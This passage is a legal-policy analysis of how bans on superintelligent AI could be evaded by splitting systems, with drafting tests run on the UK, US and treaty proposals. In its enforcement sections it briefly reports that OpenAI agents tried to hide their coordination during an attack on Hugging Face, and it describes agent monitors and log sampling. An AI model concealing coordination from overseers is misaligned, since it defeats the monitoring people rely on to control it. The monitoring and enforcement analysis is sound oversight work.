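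The extra condition is necessary because, without it, both tests give the wrong answer in the last row. The first two rows describe identical products, but the main-purpose test treats them differently because of a few emails. Treating them differently on that basis is easier to defend in a criminal trial than in a decision about which products may be sold.

An objective test needs evidence about cost and performance. If one integrated system costs £10 million a year to run, and the divided version costs £14 million and makes more mistakes, the company will struggle to justify the division on engineering grounds. If the divided version costs £7 million, the saving is an easy justification. The result of the test may also change over time. Ten years after a ban, every developer may build divided systems, and nobody will know what they would have built without the ban. Under the UK tax rule,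 one sign that an arrangement isn't abusive is that it follows an established practice HMRC has accepted. Copying this into an AI ban would need care, because a method of evasion could become accepted simply because many developers use it.

Companies that split a system for honest engineering reasons will want to know in advance how the regulator will treat the design. Roll Call reports that the proposed US department would require firms to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The plan could describe how the firm will divide a system and why, and the department could rule on it. The ruling should protect the firm only if the firm disclosed the relevant facts, and should lapse if the firm changes the design or adds a better scaffold. The main risk is that a firm could submit one design after another to find out exactly what the department will allow.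 The department could refuse to rule on a design if the firm gives no technical reason for it.

A duty to report work near the threshold would give the regulator more warning if the law counts domains across everything a developer supplies. Suppose the ban applies above ten domains and the reporting duty begins at seven. The five systems would trigger a report only if the law counted their twenty domains together. Counting all of a developer's products together would be too harsh for the ban itself, but under the reporting duty, sellers of narrow tools would only have to do some paperwork.

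Clause 23 of the UK draft would require the government to create a scheme for reporting accidental or unintended results. The scheme would protect developers only if they had taken prescribed precautions. It would suit a company whose agents had unexpectedly begun to work together. It would also make a failure to report more suspicious, because a company that knew about such a group and could have reported it safely would have trouble explaining why it didn't.

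Records matter most when a case reaches court years later. Clause 27 lets the Home Secretary order someone to preserve information, but only after officials know enough to ask for it. Clause 19 punishes people who conceal or destroy records that the draft's monitoring and precaution rules require them to keep. Neither clause requires a developer to record why it divided a system. A drafter could require large developers to keep dated records of the main alternatives they considered, with the expected cost and performance of each. Companies would write these records knowing that a prosecutor might read them, but a consistent set of test results is harder to invent than a respectable reason. Discussions with lawyers are usually privileged, so a record of the engineering choices may be the best evidence available.

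Under clause 7 of the UK draft, a company charged with intentional development also can't defend itself by arguing that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". But the prosecution must still prove that the company intended to develop or facilitate a superintelligent system, and ordinary modular design isn't enough to prove that.

### Open-ended wording and prison terms

An anti-evasion provision has to be somewhat open-ended, which makes long prison sentences for violating it hard to justify. Reason makes a related objection to the US bill, arguing that, by the sponsors' own description of current models, it would outlaw systems that leading companies already have. The bill lists the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research as a precursor characteristic, and its sponsors say that current models can automate research to build smarter AI.

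The sponsors' remark doesn't prove that every current model would be illegal, because a court would look at evidence about each model, not at a press release. But the objection is a persuasive criticism of the drafting. Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. An engineer can't tell from the bill's words whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it, and could face prison for recklessly guessing wrong.

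Requiring proof of purpose makes a vague offence fairer, because people who set out to evade a rule can hardly complain that they had no warning. US courts have accepted that a requirement of intent can reduce the problem of vagueness, though it doesn't always cure it. The requirement also makes the offence harder to prove, but a drafter who removes it for that reason should remove the prison term too.

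The usual reply is to attach the open-ended wording to licences, orders and civil penalties. The merger rule and the UK tax rule both work this way, since the consequence of losing a case under either is usually financial. Structuring is punishable by prison, but the reporting limit it evades is a fixed sum of money.

For AI, a regulator could first send the company a notice that treats the five systems as one and orders it to disconnect them. The company could challenge the notice in court, and anyone who deliberately ignored the notice could go to prison for disobeying a specific written instruction. The US bill would create suitable tools, including the charter requirement that Stan reports and, according to Tom's Guide, the loss of a company's authorisation to operate. The new department could also order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

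The UK draft comes close to this arrangement. Clause 26 lets the Home Secretary suspend, by notice, an activity that creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. Anyone who ignores the notice without a reasonable excuse faces up to two years in prison. However, the Home Secretary must reasonably believe that the person has broken the law or is likely to, and a company that has successfully avoided the law could dispute that. The draft could also allow notices to anyone who has arranged their activities to avoid the Act while preserving a result it forbids. It should also provide a quick right of appeal, because a company currently would have to seek judicial review.

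Under a system of notices, a developer faces no penalty for a first attempt at evasion. That is acceptable for an unpaid tax bill, but a superintelligent system might do irreversible harm before anyone sends a notice. Near-threshold reports would help the regulator act earlier, and the law could keep a narrow criminal offence for developers who can be shown to have set out to produce the forbidden result in pieces. Civil penalties larger than what a company can earn before officials intervene could deter other developers. In the UK draft, the civil penalties in clause 21 apply only to suppliers that fail to comply with the rules on monitoring computing power, so the clause would have to cover developers as well.

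## Defining superintelligence by what it can bring about

Under an *effects-based definition*, a system counts as superintelligent if it can bring about certain outcomes, such as the overthrow of a government. This applies whether the developer trained one large model, wrote a scaffold or connected forty small models. Officials therefore don't have to find out why a developer divided its system, which most anti-evasion provisions require.

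Such a definition can also outlast today's technology. MIRI's treaty draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, warns in its notes that a ban covering only machine learning might encourage researchers to invent kinds of AI it doesn't cover. A ban on any AI that can overthrow a government would apply however the AI was built. It would also leave chess programs legal without an exemption for narrow AI, and nobody would have to count domains or measure how well human lawyers perform.

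But a prosecutor still has to identify a system that can overthrow the government. The UK draft, the treaty draft and the second half of the US definition each apply to an AI or an AI system, so a developer can argue that no single system it built could do so.

### Three definitions and their weak points

Clause 3 of ControlAI's UK draft has two conditions: the system must be able to seriously damage national security, and to do so by overcoming the authorities or making them ineffective. An AI that designed a deadly virus might meet only the first condition, since the virus could do serious damage without the AI overcoming any authority. A hacking tool that disabled police communications for a week might meet both, although few people would call it superintelligent.

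The clause lists the authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services "and" the police. A defence lawyer could argue that a system must be able to overcome all four. The drafters probably did not mean this, and they could settle the point by writing "any of the following".

The treaty draft covers an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and the Los Angeles Times reports that the US bill uses the same two verbs. A developer could separate the two abilities by building one system that writes plans but has no tools and another that carries out instructions but is poor at planning. The bill sponsors' own description, in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, is harder to avoid by splitting the system, since it covers an AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity" and doesn't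 mention planning.

That description adds "including by overthrowing the federal government". The first summary by Sanders and Casar said "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", which might have covered a system that only flooded an election with forged videos. Both versions leave it unclear whether overthrowing one government is enough, given that most of humanity lives elsewhere. A prosecutor would say that the sponsors named this as an example of disempowering humanity, while the defence would say that it counts only if humanity as a whole loses power. Replacing "including by" with "or" would make overthrowing the federal government sufficient on its own.

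ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposal to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency, applies the term "superintelligence" to AI systems that, acting autonomously, can endanger national security, evade human control and destabilise international relations. The plural "systems" could mean a group of systems or each system in it, so the definition doesn't settle what counts as the unit. It also requires all three capabilities, so a developer could avoid it by building systems that lack one of them.

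### Changing the subject of the sentence

The earlier example involves three systems that break into government networks, manipulate officials and raise money. The table shows how three versions of the UK definition would apply to them if they could seriously damage national security only together.

| Wording | One company runs all three through an orchestrator | Three firms sell them and a criminal combines them | Nobody has combined them |
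|---|---|---|---|
| "An AI system which can cause serious damage…" | Probably covered | Doubtful | Not covered |
| "One or more AI systems which, together or separately, can cause serious damage…" | Covered | Covered | Covered, if read literally |
| "A person must not develop, combine or run artificial intelligence so as to create the ability to cause serious damage…" | The company is liable | The criminal is liable | Nobody is liable yet |

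With the words "together or separately" in the definition, nobody has to settle whether three systems count as one. But the definition covers far too much if it doesn't also require a link between the systems. All the AI systems in Britain, working together, could surely damage national security, so every spelling checker would belong to a forbidden group. The definition therefore needs an aggregation clause that limits it to systems that work together or that somebody has built or supplied to work together.

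It also needs a rule for members that contribute nothing. If the three dangerous systems share an orchestrator with a spelling checker, the four together can produce the effect, but the spelling checker's maker shouldn't be liable. Testing whether the group could still produce the effect without a given member correctly excuses the spelling checker. But if the group has two equally good hacking systems, the test wrongly excuses both, because removing either one leaves the other.

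Under a better test, a system counts if it belongs to at least one group that can produce the effect, but only with all its members. In the example, the hacking systems are H₁ and H₂, the manipulator is M, the fundraiser is F and the spelling checker is S. The groups that meet this condition are {H₁, M, F} and {H₂, M, F}, so both hacking systems count and S doesn't.

The third wording bans an activity. It uses "artificial intelligence" as a mass noun, as the 2025 public statement did, and the offense is creating an ability rather than building a countable object. The US bill seems to contain a simpler rule of this type. Common Dreams reports that it prohibits using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. Someone who uses five systems to design one weapon has clearly used AI to do it, so a court doesn't need to decide whether the five count as a single system.

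That rule is easy to write because everyone knows what a nuclear weapon is. A general ban on activities has to describe what the activities lead to, and drafters tend to go back to naming an AI or a system when they do this. Article I of the treaty, in the book version of *If Anyone Builds It*, bars states from permitting activities that "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence. But the treaty defines ASI as a kind of AI, so if a group of systems isn't "an AI", work on the group doesn't count as advancing toward ASI. Clause 7 of the UK draft has the same problem, because it prohibits activities designed to develop "an ASI system".

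Even if a ban avoids the noun, developers can still divide the activity. If three firms each do a third of the work, each can say that it created no dangerous ability. The law then needs rules, like those for separate companies, on directing other people's work and on who completes a system. An activity-based definition is still an improvement, because courts have much more experience deciding who took part in a joint crime than where one AI system ends and another begins.

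### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a product that people can easily make in parts. MIRI's treaty draft cites it as a precedent for inspections and for declaring production facilities, but the Convention's definitions are at least as useful to a drafter.

Article II defines "chemical weapons" as three kinds of thing, "together or separately": toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions specially designed to release them, and equipment specially designed for use with those munitions. An empty shell designed to spread nerve agent is therefore a chemical weapon by itself, and so is a tank of the agent with no shell.

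These words have a different effect from the similar words in the AI definition above. Under the Convention, each part is a weapon by itself, regardless of what the parts can do together. Copying the words directly into a superintelligence ban would ban each component intended for a superintelligence. The ban would cover a company that ships the parts to customers unassembled, and testers would not have to connect them.

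The Convention can treat parts this way because it defines toxic chemicals and precursors largely by purpose. They are weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". With this definition, the drafters didn't have to list every poison, and factories can still use dangerous chemicals to make plastics and medicines.

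The definition also covers *binary weapons*, which keep two less toxic chemicals apart until after firing, when they mix to form a nerve agent. The Convention's definition of a precursor expressly includes any key component of such a weapon. A government can't escape the ban by pointing out that the nerve agent doesn't exist while the shell is in storage. The company with the three dangerous systems is in much the same position if it keeps them disconnected until a customer needs them.

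The comparison fails in several places. AI components have very wide lawful uses, and there is no test like the Convention's, based on types and quantities, to separate lawful uses from unlawful ones. A pen factory has a lawful use for a few barrels of an ink solvent that is also an ingredient of mustard gas, but not for a warehouse full of it. Any advertiser has a lawful use for a model that writes persuasive text, and one copy is enough to build a dangerous group because making more costs almost nothing.

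People who make chemical weapons usually want to be able to hurt people, but someone who builds a superintelligence may sincerely want to cure cancer. An exemption for medical or industrial purposes would therefore exempt most of the developers the ban is meant to stop. The relevant purpose is creating the forbidden capability, whatever the developer hopes to do with it. Clause 7 of the UK draft takes this approach for intentional development by ruling out the defence that the work was "intended to produce benefits of any kind".

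A definition by purpose also leaves out accidents. MIRI discusses a treaty that bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people, and points out that this wording doesn't cover making such a weapon by accident. That gap is tolerable for lasers but not for AI agents, which can form a group that nobody designed, as they did at OpenAI in July 2026. The Convention's approach therefore suits components made for a known plan, and a definition by effect has to cover everything else.

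A court may also read a broad definition narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court interpreted the statute that implements the Convention and repeats its definition. Carol Anne Bond had spread irritating chemicals on a rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and the victim burned her thumb. The chemicals were toxic and Bond's purpose wasn't peaceful, but the majority held that the statute didn't cover the attack, partly because nobody would ordinarily call it chemical warfare and partly because Congress hadn't made clear that it meant to reach local crimes usually left to the states. A court might likewise refuse to call five connected business programs a "superintelligence". A drafter who wants to cover such a group should list it in the statute as an example.

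### Proving an effect that nobody can test

The main objection to effects-based definitions is that nobody can safely test for the effect itself. A tester can't let a system try to destroy humanity, and nobody would be left to prosecute the developer if it succeeded. Officials have to predict the effect from smaller tests, such as whether the system can break into a simulated network. Clause 25 of the UK draft helps by letting inspectors test a system without the developer watching, so the developer can't easily train it to do badly on those tests. But honest experts could still disagree about whether the results show that the system could defeat the armed forces, and that disagreement could prevent a prosecutor from proving the case beyond reasonable doubt.

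Whether a system is banned also depends on the defenders. If the government repairs its networks, a system that could have subverted it last year may no longer be able to, and would then become legal without having changed. Cutting the government's cyber defences could likewise make a legal system illegal. A drafter could keep the comparison constant by specifying the authorities "as they stood" on a given date, though this would gradually become unrealistic.

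A developer may also claim that its system can't damage anything because it runs in a sealed building with no internet connection. The word "can" in Clause 3 leaves room for this argument. A safer wording would cover a system that could cause the damage "if given access to the internet, money and people willing to follow its instructions". Without those words, a company could legally build a superintelligence and break the law only when it gave the system such access.

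MIRI writes in its notes that it would prefer to limit training by what the trained system can do, but admits that nobody can confidently predict this beforehand. The treaty and UK drafts therefore regulate both the effect and a *proxy*, something easier to measure.

### The treaty's limits on training

The treaty draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23. States must report runs above 10^22 in advance, with all the code and data, and inspectors from the United States and China must approve them in person. MIRI's *Summary* explains that these figures are meant to prevent superintelligence while leaving out most household and personal use.

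The limits complement the rule on chips, which allows at most 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At full speed, such a cluster performs about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so it would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

Under the draft, work that exceeds the limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A government then needs to prove only how much computing power the developer used. Because the assumption concerns only the developer's aim, it supports a charge of seeking to build a superintelligence but doesn't prove that one exists. It would also fit badly into criminal law. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. A national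 law could avoid the problem by making it an offence simply to exceed the limits.

The assumption doesn't help against a developer who stays within the limits, and splitting the system makes staying within them easier. In the earlier example, a developer avoided reporting by training one model further in a hundred small runs. A rule that added up the runs on each model would prevent this, but the developer could instead make a hundred copies of a powerful model published before the treaty and give each copy only one small training run, each in a different field.

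Splitting is riskier for a developer between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A developer could train five specialised models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each, but inspectors would see all five and can ask for any further documents. The international authority can also pause "a training run or class of training runs" if monitoring shows worrying capabilities, and the word "class" would allow it to treat the five as related. The draft also forbids states to break up chip clusters to evade the rules, but it has no equivalent rule for training runs.

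An older treaty shows how to write a rule that counts separate parts together. MIRI cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical caps. Setting off two 100-kiloton explosions side by side would have largely defeated the purpose of such a cap. A 1990 protocol therefore counted explosions as one test, and added up their yields, if they took place within a tenth of a second and within a circle two kilometres across. A government could still avoid the rule by firing the second device a second later, but both governments knew which yields they had to add.

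The training limits also weaken with time. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP four years from now would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP today (3^4 = 81). The draft restricts research into better algorithms partly for this reason. It also lets the head of the authority change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change lasts thirty days, after which the United States and China must both agree.

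MIRI also acknowledges that its framework is limited by its focus on preventing training. If somebody has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when used, governments would need controls on inference too.

### The UK draft's precursors

The UK draft regulates *precursors*, things that lead towards superintelligence. Clause 4 covers resources, including computing power. Clause 5 covers four skills: attacking computer networks, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. Clause 6 covers research aims, including automated AI research.

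Clauses 7 and 8 connect the skills and aims to the main offence. Work designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of the skills, or work on a listed research aim, counts as facilitating superintelligence. Under clause 8, a developer who ignores the precautions the government prescribes can be found reckless for that reason, unless there is evidence to the contrary. A prosecutor can therefore win a case without showing that any system could defeat the police.

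But "material improvement" is a threshold too. Clause 13 defines an improvement as material if an expert would see "a meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity" in that skill. Suppose a system breaks into 20 per cent of test networks, and each monthly update adds two percentage points. An expert might not call any single update meaningful, yet after twenty months the system breaks into 60 per cent. The drafters could fix this by having the expert compare each version with the system a year earlier. They should also repeat the definition in clauses 7 and 8, because clause 13 applies it only "for the purposes of this section".

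A developer could also divide a skill between systems. The draft defines the hacking skill as the ability to gain unauthorised access independently. If one system finds weaknesses and another exploits them, the developer can say that neither gains access independently. The word "system's" in clause 13 supports that argument, because it directs the expert to look at one system at a time.

Automated research is even easier to split, in this case between the AI and a person. Clause 6 applies only if the AI acts with "material autonomy", which requires that no person has specified or approved its objectives and methods before each material stage. A company could avoid the clause by paying an engineer just to click "approve" before each stage. Clause 5 disregards such nominal human involvement, but only for the four skills, and one added line would extend that rule to clause 6.

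| Proxy | What officials measure | How a developer could split it |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty's training limits | FLOP in each run | Use many runs or many copies |
| UK resources | Each customer's share of a supplier's computing power | Rent through several subsidiaries |
| UK skills | Improvement in one system's skill | Make small updates, or divide the skill between two systems |
| UK research aims | Research that AI does without human approval | Have a person approve every stage |

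Each proxy therefore needs its own rule for counting the parts of a split system together. Even without such rules, limits on several proxies are harder to avoid than a limit on one, because a developer has to stay under all of them at once. The hundred copies in the earlier example stay under the training limits, but if some of them become much better at hacking, their developer may still break the UK rule on skills.

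A different risk of having several proxies is that a developer who satisfies them all will claim to have done everything the law required. Clause 7 of the UK draft rejects this defence for voluntary codes of practice, but not for precautions that the law prescribes. The drafters should add that following those precautions doesn't excuse anyone who intends to create the forbidden capability, or who has seen clear evidence that a group of systems already has it.

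## Trying a complete draft on test cases

An effects-based definition, an aggregation clause, a rule on elicited capability and an anti-evasion provision fit into four sentences. Testing them together on examples exposes gaps and overreach that are hard to see when each provision is read alone.

> *This draft is an illustration. Nobody has proposed it.*
>
> 1. A person must not intentionally or recklessly, alone or with others, develop, assemble or run an AI system that, if it had internet access, money and people willing to follow its instructions, could seriously damage national security by overcoming or disabling the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.
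> 2. A group of AI systems, whoever owns them, counts as one AI system if on three or more days in any 30-day period its members work on parts of the same task or receive tasks from software that chooses among them, or if somebody has built or supplied them to work in either way, but the group's abilities exclude any that depend on people's skill or judgement.
> 3. An AI system has an ability if somebody could readily, within a budget that the regulator publishes, make it show that ability by changing its settings, software, tools or inference compute, or by training it further, unless the ability comes mainly from a tool they add.
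> 4. If somebody divides AI systems, or the work of developing or running them, in a way that no reasonable developer would choose without this law, and the division substantially preserves an ability that sentence 1 forbids, the regulator may by notice treat the parts as one AI system and order their owners to disconnect, withdraw or destroy them.

A real bill would also need penalties, licences and reporting duties.

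Suppose that in each case the ban should cover, the parts together could overcome the government if somebody connected them well, but no part could do so alone. Each column of the table adds one sentence to the draft, so a change along a row shows which sentence decides the case. "Caught" means that a forbidden system exists or, in the last column, that the regulator can treat the parts as one system. Guilt still depends on intent or recklessness. Harmless cases that aren't caught are marked "allowed" instead of "missed".

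| Case | Sentence 1 alone | Adding 2 | Adding 3 | Adding 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five specialised systems behind a router | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| 1,000 copies of a permitted model under one coordinator | Uncertain | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A permitted model with a stranger's scaffold | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The same model without the scaffold | Missed | Missed | Uncertain | Uncertain |
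| Three contract partners, each running one stage | Missed | Uncertain | Uncertain | Caught |
| A cloud host with unrelated customers | Allowed | Allowed | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| A university whose experts use AI tools | Uncertain | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A widely used open-source library | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A laboratory running 30,000 agents | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |

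### Cases the ban should cover

Sentence 1 doesn't cover the company with five specialised systems, because its router sends each request to one system and never combines their skills. Sentence 2 treats the five as one AI system, but that system still can't carry out a long operation. Sentence 3 brings it under the ban, because replacing the router with an orchestrator is only a change of software. Without sentence 3, the company could write the orchestrator, leave it switched off and stay legal. Sentence 2 is still needed, because otherwise there might be no single system for sentence 3 to apply to. If the core counted domains instead of effects, sentence 2 would be enough to ban the system.

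Sentence 1 alone doesn't make clear whether the 1,000 copies and their coordinator are one system. A judge could well decide that they are, but the company would answer that it is running one lawful product a thousand times. Sentence 2 settles the question because the copies work on parts of the same task.

Sentence 3 can then forbid even a single copy of the model, which a drafter might not expect. Suppose each copy costs £4 an hour to run, so that a thousand copies cost about £2.9 million for 30 days, and the regulator's budget is £10 million. Anybody with that money could make the model overcome the government by running more copies. Under sentence 3, the model therefore already has the forbidden ability, and a person running one copy is running a forbidden system. That person would be innocent unless they knew of the risk or recklessly ignored it, but the model would no longer be permitted.

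That is the right result for a model with published weights, because nobody can stop a stranger from renting the computers. It is too harsh for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, since the developer can refuse to give any customer a thousand coordinated copies. The drafter could exclude extra copies from sentence 3 if the developer controls access and enforces a limit on copies per customer.

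A stranger who adds a scaffold to a permitted model has assembled a forbidden system, so sentence 1 alone covers the combination. If the drafter deleted the word "assemble", the stranger could still be guilty of running the system, but someone who built it and handed it to a customer might not be guilty of anything.

The model without the scaffold is a harder case, because the answer depends on how easily somebody could have added one. Sentence 3 covers a scaffold that takes a weekend to write from public code, but probably not one that takes a team of experts a year. If the experts then publish their work, the ban covers the model from that day, so sentence 3 should specify the date used to judge how easily a scaffold could be added. The date of testing makes sense for deciding whether the model may stay on sale, and the date of release for deciding whether its developer committed a crime.

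The contract partners expose a flaw in sentence 2. Suppose the first company's system raises money, the second's breaks into government networks, and the third's manipulates officials. Each stage begins six weeks after the last one ends, so no two systems work within the same 30-day period. A prosecutor would rely on the words "built or supplied", and the partners would reply that they bought general products made for other customers. Sentence 3 doesn't help, because it covers what a system can do, not whether three systems count as one.

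Sentence 4 covers the partners if the six-week gaps have no technical purpose. But it applies only after the regulator gives notice, so the partners face no penalty for stages they finish before the regulator finds them. It would be better to add "or if a contract gives them parts of the same task" to sentence 2. The words "alone or with others" in sentence 1 are also needed, because without them each partner could say that it ran only a third of the forbidden system.

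### Cases it should leave alone

A cloud host rents computers to thousands of customers whose agents are unrelated. Its scheduling software decides which machine handles each job, and a prosecutor could read this as "software that chooses among" the customers' systems. Sentence 2 would then treat all those systems as one group. The group would be harmless as it stands, but sentence 3 would let a tester connect its members with an orchestrator, and thousands of systems connected that way might well be dangerous.

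The drafter can prevent this by writing "software that chooses among them according to what each can do". A scheduler chooses according to which machine is free, so it would no longer count as linking anything, but the company's router still would. A host that sells a service that automatically picks the best model would also remain covered, as it should be.

The university's physicists, doctors and security researchers could do a lot of damage with their AI tools if they wanted to. The last part of sentence 2 protects the university by not counting the experts' skill as part of the system's. Under sentence 1 alone, the case is uncertain, because a prosecutor could treat a professor of computer security as one of the "people willing to follow its instructions" and add her knowledge to the system's.

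A tester can reconcile the two sentences by replacing the experts with willing helpers who have no special training. If the tools then fail, the ability came from the experts. If the tools still succeed, the university has a forbidden system, and being a university should not exempt it.

The open-source library is free code that thousands of developers build into their products to pass messages between agents. It contains no model, and two products that use it don't share a task merely because they share some code. Sentence 1 doesn't cover the library's maintainers, because they have not developed, assembled or run an AI system.

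Adding the verb "facilitate", as ControlAI's UK draft does, would make this case uncertain. Suppose a maintainer reads that criminals have used the library to coordinate hacking agents, and then releases an update. A prosecutor could call that reckless, and the maintainer would have to rely on the UK draft's narrow defence for individuals. The maintainer also can't withdraw the code from the thousands of people who already have it. A drafter who needs a facilitation offence could exempt general-purpose software whose authors publish it without knowing of a particular forbidden project.

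### A laboratory running 30,000 agents

According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic said that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, doing research and engineering. It also said that its AI model, Claude, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any measured area.

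On these facts, a court could not convict the laboratory under the illustrative draft. No published evidence shows that the agents could overcome a government, and their number doesn't prove that they could. The first cell is uncertain because outsiders haven't tested the agents together.

Sentence 2 adds a second doubt because it doesn't define a task. All 30,000 agents may be one system if "build the next model" is one task, but they form thousands of small groups if each experiment is a task. The drafter could define a task as work towards a result that one person or program has requested, which would usually produce the smaller groups. Every agent's actions also pass through a monitor before the agent carries them out. The monitor shouldn't count as a link, because it blocks actions and doesn't assign work, and counting it would give laboratories a reason to switch it off.

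Sentence 3 makes the boundary between groups less important. The laboratory controls the agents, the computers and the platform, so it could easily assign far more agents to one job than it normally does. It then matters more what a large coordinated group could achieve with untrained helpers in place of the company's researchers, and only a test can show that. Sentence 4 adds nothing, because a company that runs agents to speed up its research has an obvious reason to do so even without a ban.

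A legislature may be more worried about what the agents are building than about what they could do today. The four sentences don't address that, but the UK draft makes it an offence to intentionally work on automated AI research unless a person specifies or approves the objectives and methods before each material stage. If a researcher asks Claude to make training cheaper and checks only the finished result, Claude has chosen the methods without approval. Much of the 26 per cent could meet that description, although the company could dispute whether the work is research by AI "to a substantial extent".

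The sponsors of the US bill describe a similar aim less precisely, promising in the release in the Orlando Advocate to halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The laboratory would answer that its AI works with humans, not instead of them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR's reviewers concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That supports the laboratory's answer for now, but it's a poor basis for a permanent exemption.

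### What an enforcer would have to prove

| Case | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Routing logs; a joint test with an orchestrator | The company |
| 1,000 copies | Messages between the copies and the coordinator; records of how many ran | The company and its cloud host |
| Stranger's scaffold | The scaffold's code; the developer's own tests of the model | The stranger and the developer |
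| Contract partners | Contracts and delivery dates; a joint test of all three systems | Each partner holds part |
| Cloud host | The scheduler's rules; customer records | The host |
| University | A test with helpers in place of the experts | The university |
| Library | The code; what its maintainers knew | The public and the maintainers |
| Laboratory | Task assignments and agent logs; a joint test | The laboratory |

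In most of these cases, the suspect holds the best evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that information about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. An outsider can learn much more with access, as METR's review of Anthropic shows. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR received internal data from the company over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. But Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish about its estimates.

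McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Evidence in a criminal trial that a system is a superintelligence might likewise teach people how to build one, so the law should let a court hear it in private.

Clause 25 of the UK draft lets the government disclose only "high-level or aggregated conclusions" from its tests of an AI system, so that developers can't train their systems to pass. But a defendant facing life imprisonment would need the detailed results to challenge them. The clause needs an exception for court proceedings, with limits on who may see the material.

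The same clause lets inspectors operate and test an AI system but doesn't say that they may connect it to somebody else's. In the case of the three partners, the only test that matters is of their systems connected together. The clause also doesn't let inspectors enter a private home, where a stranger might well run a scaffold, so the police would need an ordinary search warrant.

Logs of agent traffic can show that agents shared a task, but there are far too many logs for people to read. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. Anthropic's monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. The system also checks for behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, and a regulator would want records of that kind.

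An investigator can save work by reading a random sample of the logs. Suppose 1,000 of the 30,000 agents share a forbidden task. A random sample of 89 agents has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, since (29/30)^89 is about 0.05. If only 100 agents share the task, the same chance requires a sample of about 900. This assumes that an agent's log reveals its membership in the group. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their coordination in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so an investigator should also compare the logs with network records that the agents can't edit.

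Compute records are harder to falsify because a supplier often holds a second copy. The UK draft requires designated suppliers to record how much computing power each customer receives and, so far as they know, its purpose. Any supplier, designated or not, must report a customer it knows or suspects is using that power to commit an offence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further by having governments register the chips in every large cluster, including their serial numbers and connections, and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors could measure power use and rerun declared work to check that a company had described it truthfully.

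These records could show that somebody ran a thousand copies, but not that the copies worked together. The treaty's checks are mainly meant to distinguish training from ordinary use. Rerunning is also less informative for agents that interact with people and websites, because the replies may differ the second time.

For the laboratory, financial records could help show how much of the work still depends on people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking metrics that include the capital share of research spending, roughly the part that goes to things like computing power instead of staff. A rising share would justify a closer inspection because it would suggest that AI is replacing researchers. It wouldn't be proof by itself, since the company might just be running larger experiments.

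Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its employees have, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Evaluators with that access could see task assignments as the company makes them. But the company could withdraw the access, so a ban should give the regulator the same access by law.

### A checklist for other drafts

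Somebody judging another draft can put these questions to its text.

1. What is the unit? If the ban applies to "an AI system", find the words that decide whether five connected systems are one.
2. Does the definition cover a router, an orchestrator and a menu that lets the customer choose? If it treats them differently, is that deliberate?
3. Would the link between systems also join a cloud host's customers, or two companies' agents that once arranged a meeting?
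4. Does the period still work if the stages run months apart?
5. Does the law judge a system as sold, or by what somebody could readily make it do? Look for a budget, a date and a rule on extra copies.
6. If three companies each do a third of the work, which of them has committed the offence? Check every verb, especially whether "develop" includes assembling.
7. Do experts' skills count towards the system's abilities? Try a university and a large bank.
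8. Would the anti-evasion provision punish a developer that removes a dangerous ability in order to comply?
9. Can inspectors connect systems that belong to different owners, obtain logs from suppliers and use the results in court?
10. Delete each provision in turn and run the cases again. If no result changes, either the provision is unnecessary or the list of cases is too short.
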